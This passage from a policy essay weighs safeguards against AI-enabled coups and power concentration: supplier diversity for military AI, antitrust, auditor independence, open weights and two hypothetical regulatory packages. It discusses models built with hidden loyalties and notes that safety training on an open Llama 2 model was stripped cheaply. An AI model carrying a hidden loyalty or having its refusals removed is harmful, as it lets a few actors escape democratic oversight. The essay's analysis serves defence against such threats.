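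Buying from several suppliers makes it less likely that a whole machine army is disloyal, but more likely that part of it is. Suppose each of three suppliers has an independent 10% chance of having built in a hidden loyalty. The chance that all three have is one in a thousand, but the chance that at least one has is 27%. One disloyal third of the army could be enough for a coup unless the other two thirds are ready to resist it. The political scientist Erica De Bruin found that rulers who set up rival security forces made coups more likely to fail but did not deter officers from attempting them. Creating a new force also made an attempt more likely in the following year.

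Davidson and his co-authors also warn against a single national AI project unless other risks make it necessary. A government could accept all their other advice and still increase the danger by choosing the auditors itself. A president could justify putting allies in charge of supervising a technology company by claiming to fear that the company would attempt a coup.

### Antitrust, public computers and access for the courts

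Antitrust law keeps rival AI companies independent, which makes exclusive access less likely. It can also force a dominant company to share its technology. In 1956 the US government made the telephone monopoly Bell license its existing patents for free. The economist Martin Watzinger and colleagues estimated that this increased later inventions based on those patents by 17%, mostly at young and small companies. The licensing had no such effect in telephone equipment, where Bell could still shut out competitors. Sharing a technology therefore does little for newcomers if the old monopoly still controls their route to customers, which for AI companies includes chips and cloud computing.

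Antitrust does not directly limit surveillance, and more competitors may mean more companies willing to sell to the police. A ruler can also abuse antitrust law by bringing cases only against companies that refuse to cooperate.

Public computing resources would let universities and small companies build models without a large company's help. SB 53 set up a group to plan one such system, CalCompute. Public funding is still far too small to produce a rival at the frontier. New York is backing a new AI research centre at Binghamton with $55 million, as Chip Dispatch notes, while a new frontier model costs billions. That money could still pay researchers to examine other developers' models, which is perhaps a better use of it.

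Courts, legislatures and auditors also need good AI of their own. A court that uses a weak model to examine a programme run by a strong one may see only what the government wants it to see. The coups paper therefore recommends sharing powerful AI across the branches of government. Each branch would need its own contract, so that the president could not cut off the judges' access, and preferably a different supplier, so that a hidden loyalty in one supplier's model could not influence them all. Congress has neglected this kind of expertise before. In 1995 it closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which advised members on science.

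### The argument over open weights

The best argument for open-weight models is that nobody can take them back once they are released. A president can order a company to cut off a newspaper or an opposition party, but cannot delete a file from thousands of computers. People can also use these models without showing identification or letting a company record their questions, and researchers can study them for hidden loyalties without the developer's permission. If a company withdraws its best AI from sale, open models limit how far behind the public falls. Unlike most other safeguards, open models still offer protection when the regulator is corrupt and the courts are slow.

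The strongest argument against open weights is that a model's refusals stop being a reliable safeguard. In 2023 researchers removed most of the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for under $200. A government could do the same with a model trained to reject unlawful orders. A surveillance state that runs an open model also has no supplier who might object or be forced to cut it off. The AI that sorted American officials' replies to the 2025 resignation offer was reportedly an open Llama model, so Meta did not need to approve the work. Equal access to the weights also doesn't give everyone equal power, because a dissident can question a model on a laptop, but having it read everyone's messages takes a data centre like a ministry's.

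Open models also pose an indirect danger. If terrorists used one to kill many people, the public might demand the kind of monitoring that Bostrom describes.

Stopping new open releases now, though, would do little to limit surveillance. Security services already have cheap models that can read messages and summarise files, and a ban cannot recall them. Preventing exclusive access, by contrast, requires open models that keep up with the frontier. The balance on these two routes therefore favours continued release for most models. That could change for a model that was much better at running armed machines or designing weapons, because its release would give a dictator capabilities that older models lack. Delaying the release of such a model by several months would give defenders some time, but if officials could extend the delay indefinitely, it would amount to a licensing requirement.

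### Regulators that are harder to capture

Who pays an auditor affects what the auditor reports. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally chose and paid the firms that checked their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment in which a central fund paid some auditors a fixed fee, the researchers assigned them to factories at random, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. These auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and their factories polluted less.

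Anthropic's draft bill would let AI companies pay their own evaluators if payment is "not contingent on the evaluations' results". This would not remove the problem found in Gujarat, because a company could still hire a more lenient evaluator the next year. Paying evaluators from a tax on all large developers and assigning them at random would be much safer.

California's SB 813 creates a voluntary system of state-approved auditors, and AB 1405 will make AI auditors register and meet independence standards from 2029 (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). Neither forces a developer to accept an audit. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to admit evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. Without a federal requirement, however, a company can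 ask evaluators to leave. Amodei now wants federal law to require evaluators with employee-like access (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

The evidence on officials who move to industry is mixed. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that US patent examiners granted more patents to law firms that later hired them. But a study of lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission found that those who left for firms defending companies had tended to be tougher enforcers, perhaps to show off their skill. A long ban on such moves would also deter the engineers an AI regulator most needs. A shorter, well-paid waiting period seems better.

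Expiry dates force supporters of a power to win another vote to keep it. England's press licensing ended in 1695 because Parliament did not renew it, and in 2015 an approaching deadline helped persuade Congress to end the National Security Agency's bulk collection of phone records. Deadlines fail when fear persists, as in France, which declared a state of emergency after the 2015 Paris attacks, extended it six times, and then put several of its powers into ordinary law in 2017. Expiry dates are best attached to powers, such as a licensing office's right to refuse, and not to protections, because the police benefit when a warrant rule lapses.

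Judicial review can stop both a biased licensing decision and an illegal surveillance programme, but only if someone brings a case. In February 2013 the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to foreign intelligence surveillance because the plaintiffs could not prove that they were being watched. Four months later Edward Snowden's leaks revealed the collection of phone records, and in 2015 an appeals court ruled that programme unlawful. A company knows when it has been refused a licence and can sue, but people on a secret list cannot sue over surveillance they don't know about. Courts are therefore a better safeguard against capture than against surveillance, unless the law requires the government to disclose its surveillance systems.

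### A choice between two packages

A hypothetical democracy has five frontier AI companies, and its legislature can pass one of two packages. The first is a strict licence. Nobody may train a powerful model without permission from an office that reports to the president, but government agencies may use AI for anything not already illegal. The second places strict limits on the state. The police and the security service need a warrant for purchased data, may not rank people by their politics, and may not let machines use force on civilians without a human decision. Developers only have to publish safety plans, report incidents and admit independent evaluators.

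| What someone tries | Strict licence | Strict limits on the state |
|---|---|---|
| An executive hides a loyalty in a model | Inspectors may find it and can block the model | Evaluators may find it but cannot block the model |
| A president demands an obedient supplier | The president can withdraw licences until a company agrees | The president has to find a willing company or break the law |
| The security service lists government critics | Probably legal | Illegal, though it may stay secret for years |
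| Terrorists seek help from AI | Harder | Easier, and an attack could turn voters against the limits |

Suppose the president decides never to leave office. Under the strict licence, the president could spend two years refusing licences to unfriendly companies and combining the government's databases without giving any official a clear reason to object. By the time an order was plainly illegal, there might be only one AI supplier left and a file on everyone who could resist. Under the strict limits on the state, the president would have to break the law much earlier. Soldiers and officials might obey anyway, but an open violation would give them a shared moment to refuse.

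The second package is weaker against companies. If one of the five moved far ahead, withdrew its best model from sale and learned to control it reliably, evaluators could warn of the danger but would need the government to act. In nonplus's rough estimates, company leaders acting without a head of government accounted for about 8 percentage points of a 23% risk of extreme power concentration. A strict licence that halved their share would remove 4 points, but an increase of just over a quarter in the remaining 15 would cancel the benefit. The estimates leave out countries that only repress their own people, and including them would strengthen the case for limiting the state.

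Neither package would help people who already live under a dictator, since many dictators would gladly pass the first and none would pass the second. In a democracy, a later legislature could also fix the second more easily, because it would have to defeat a few companies rather than a government that might know a lot about each legislator.
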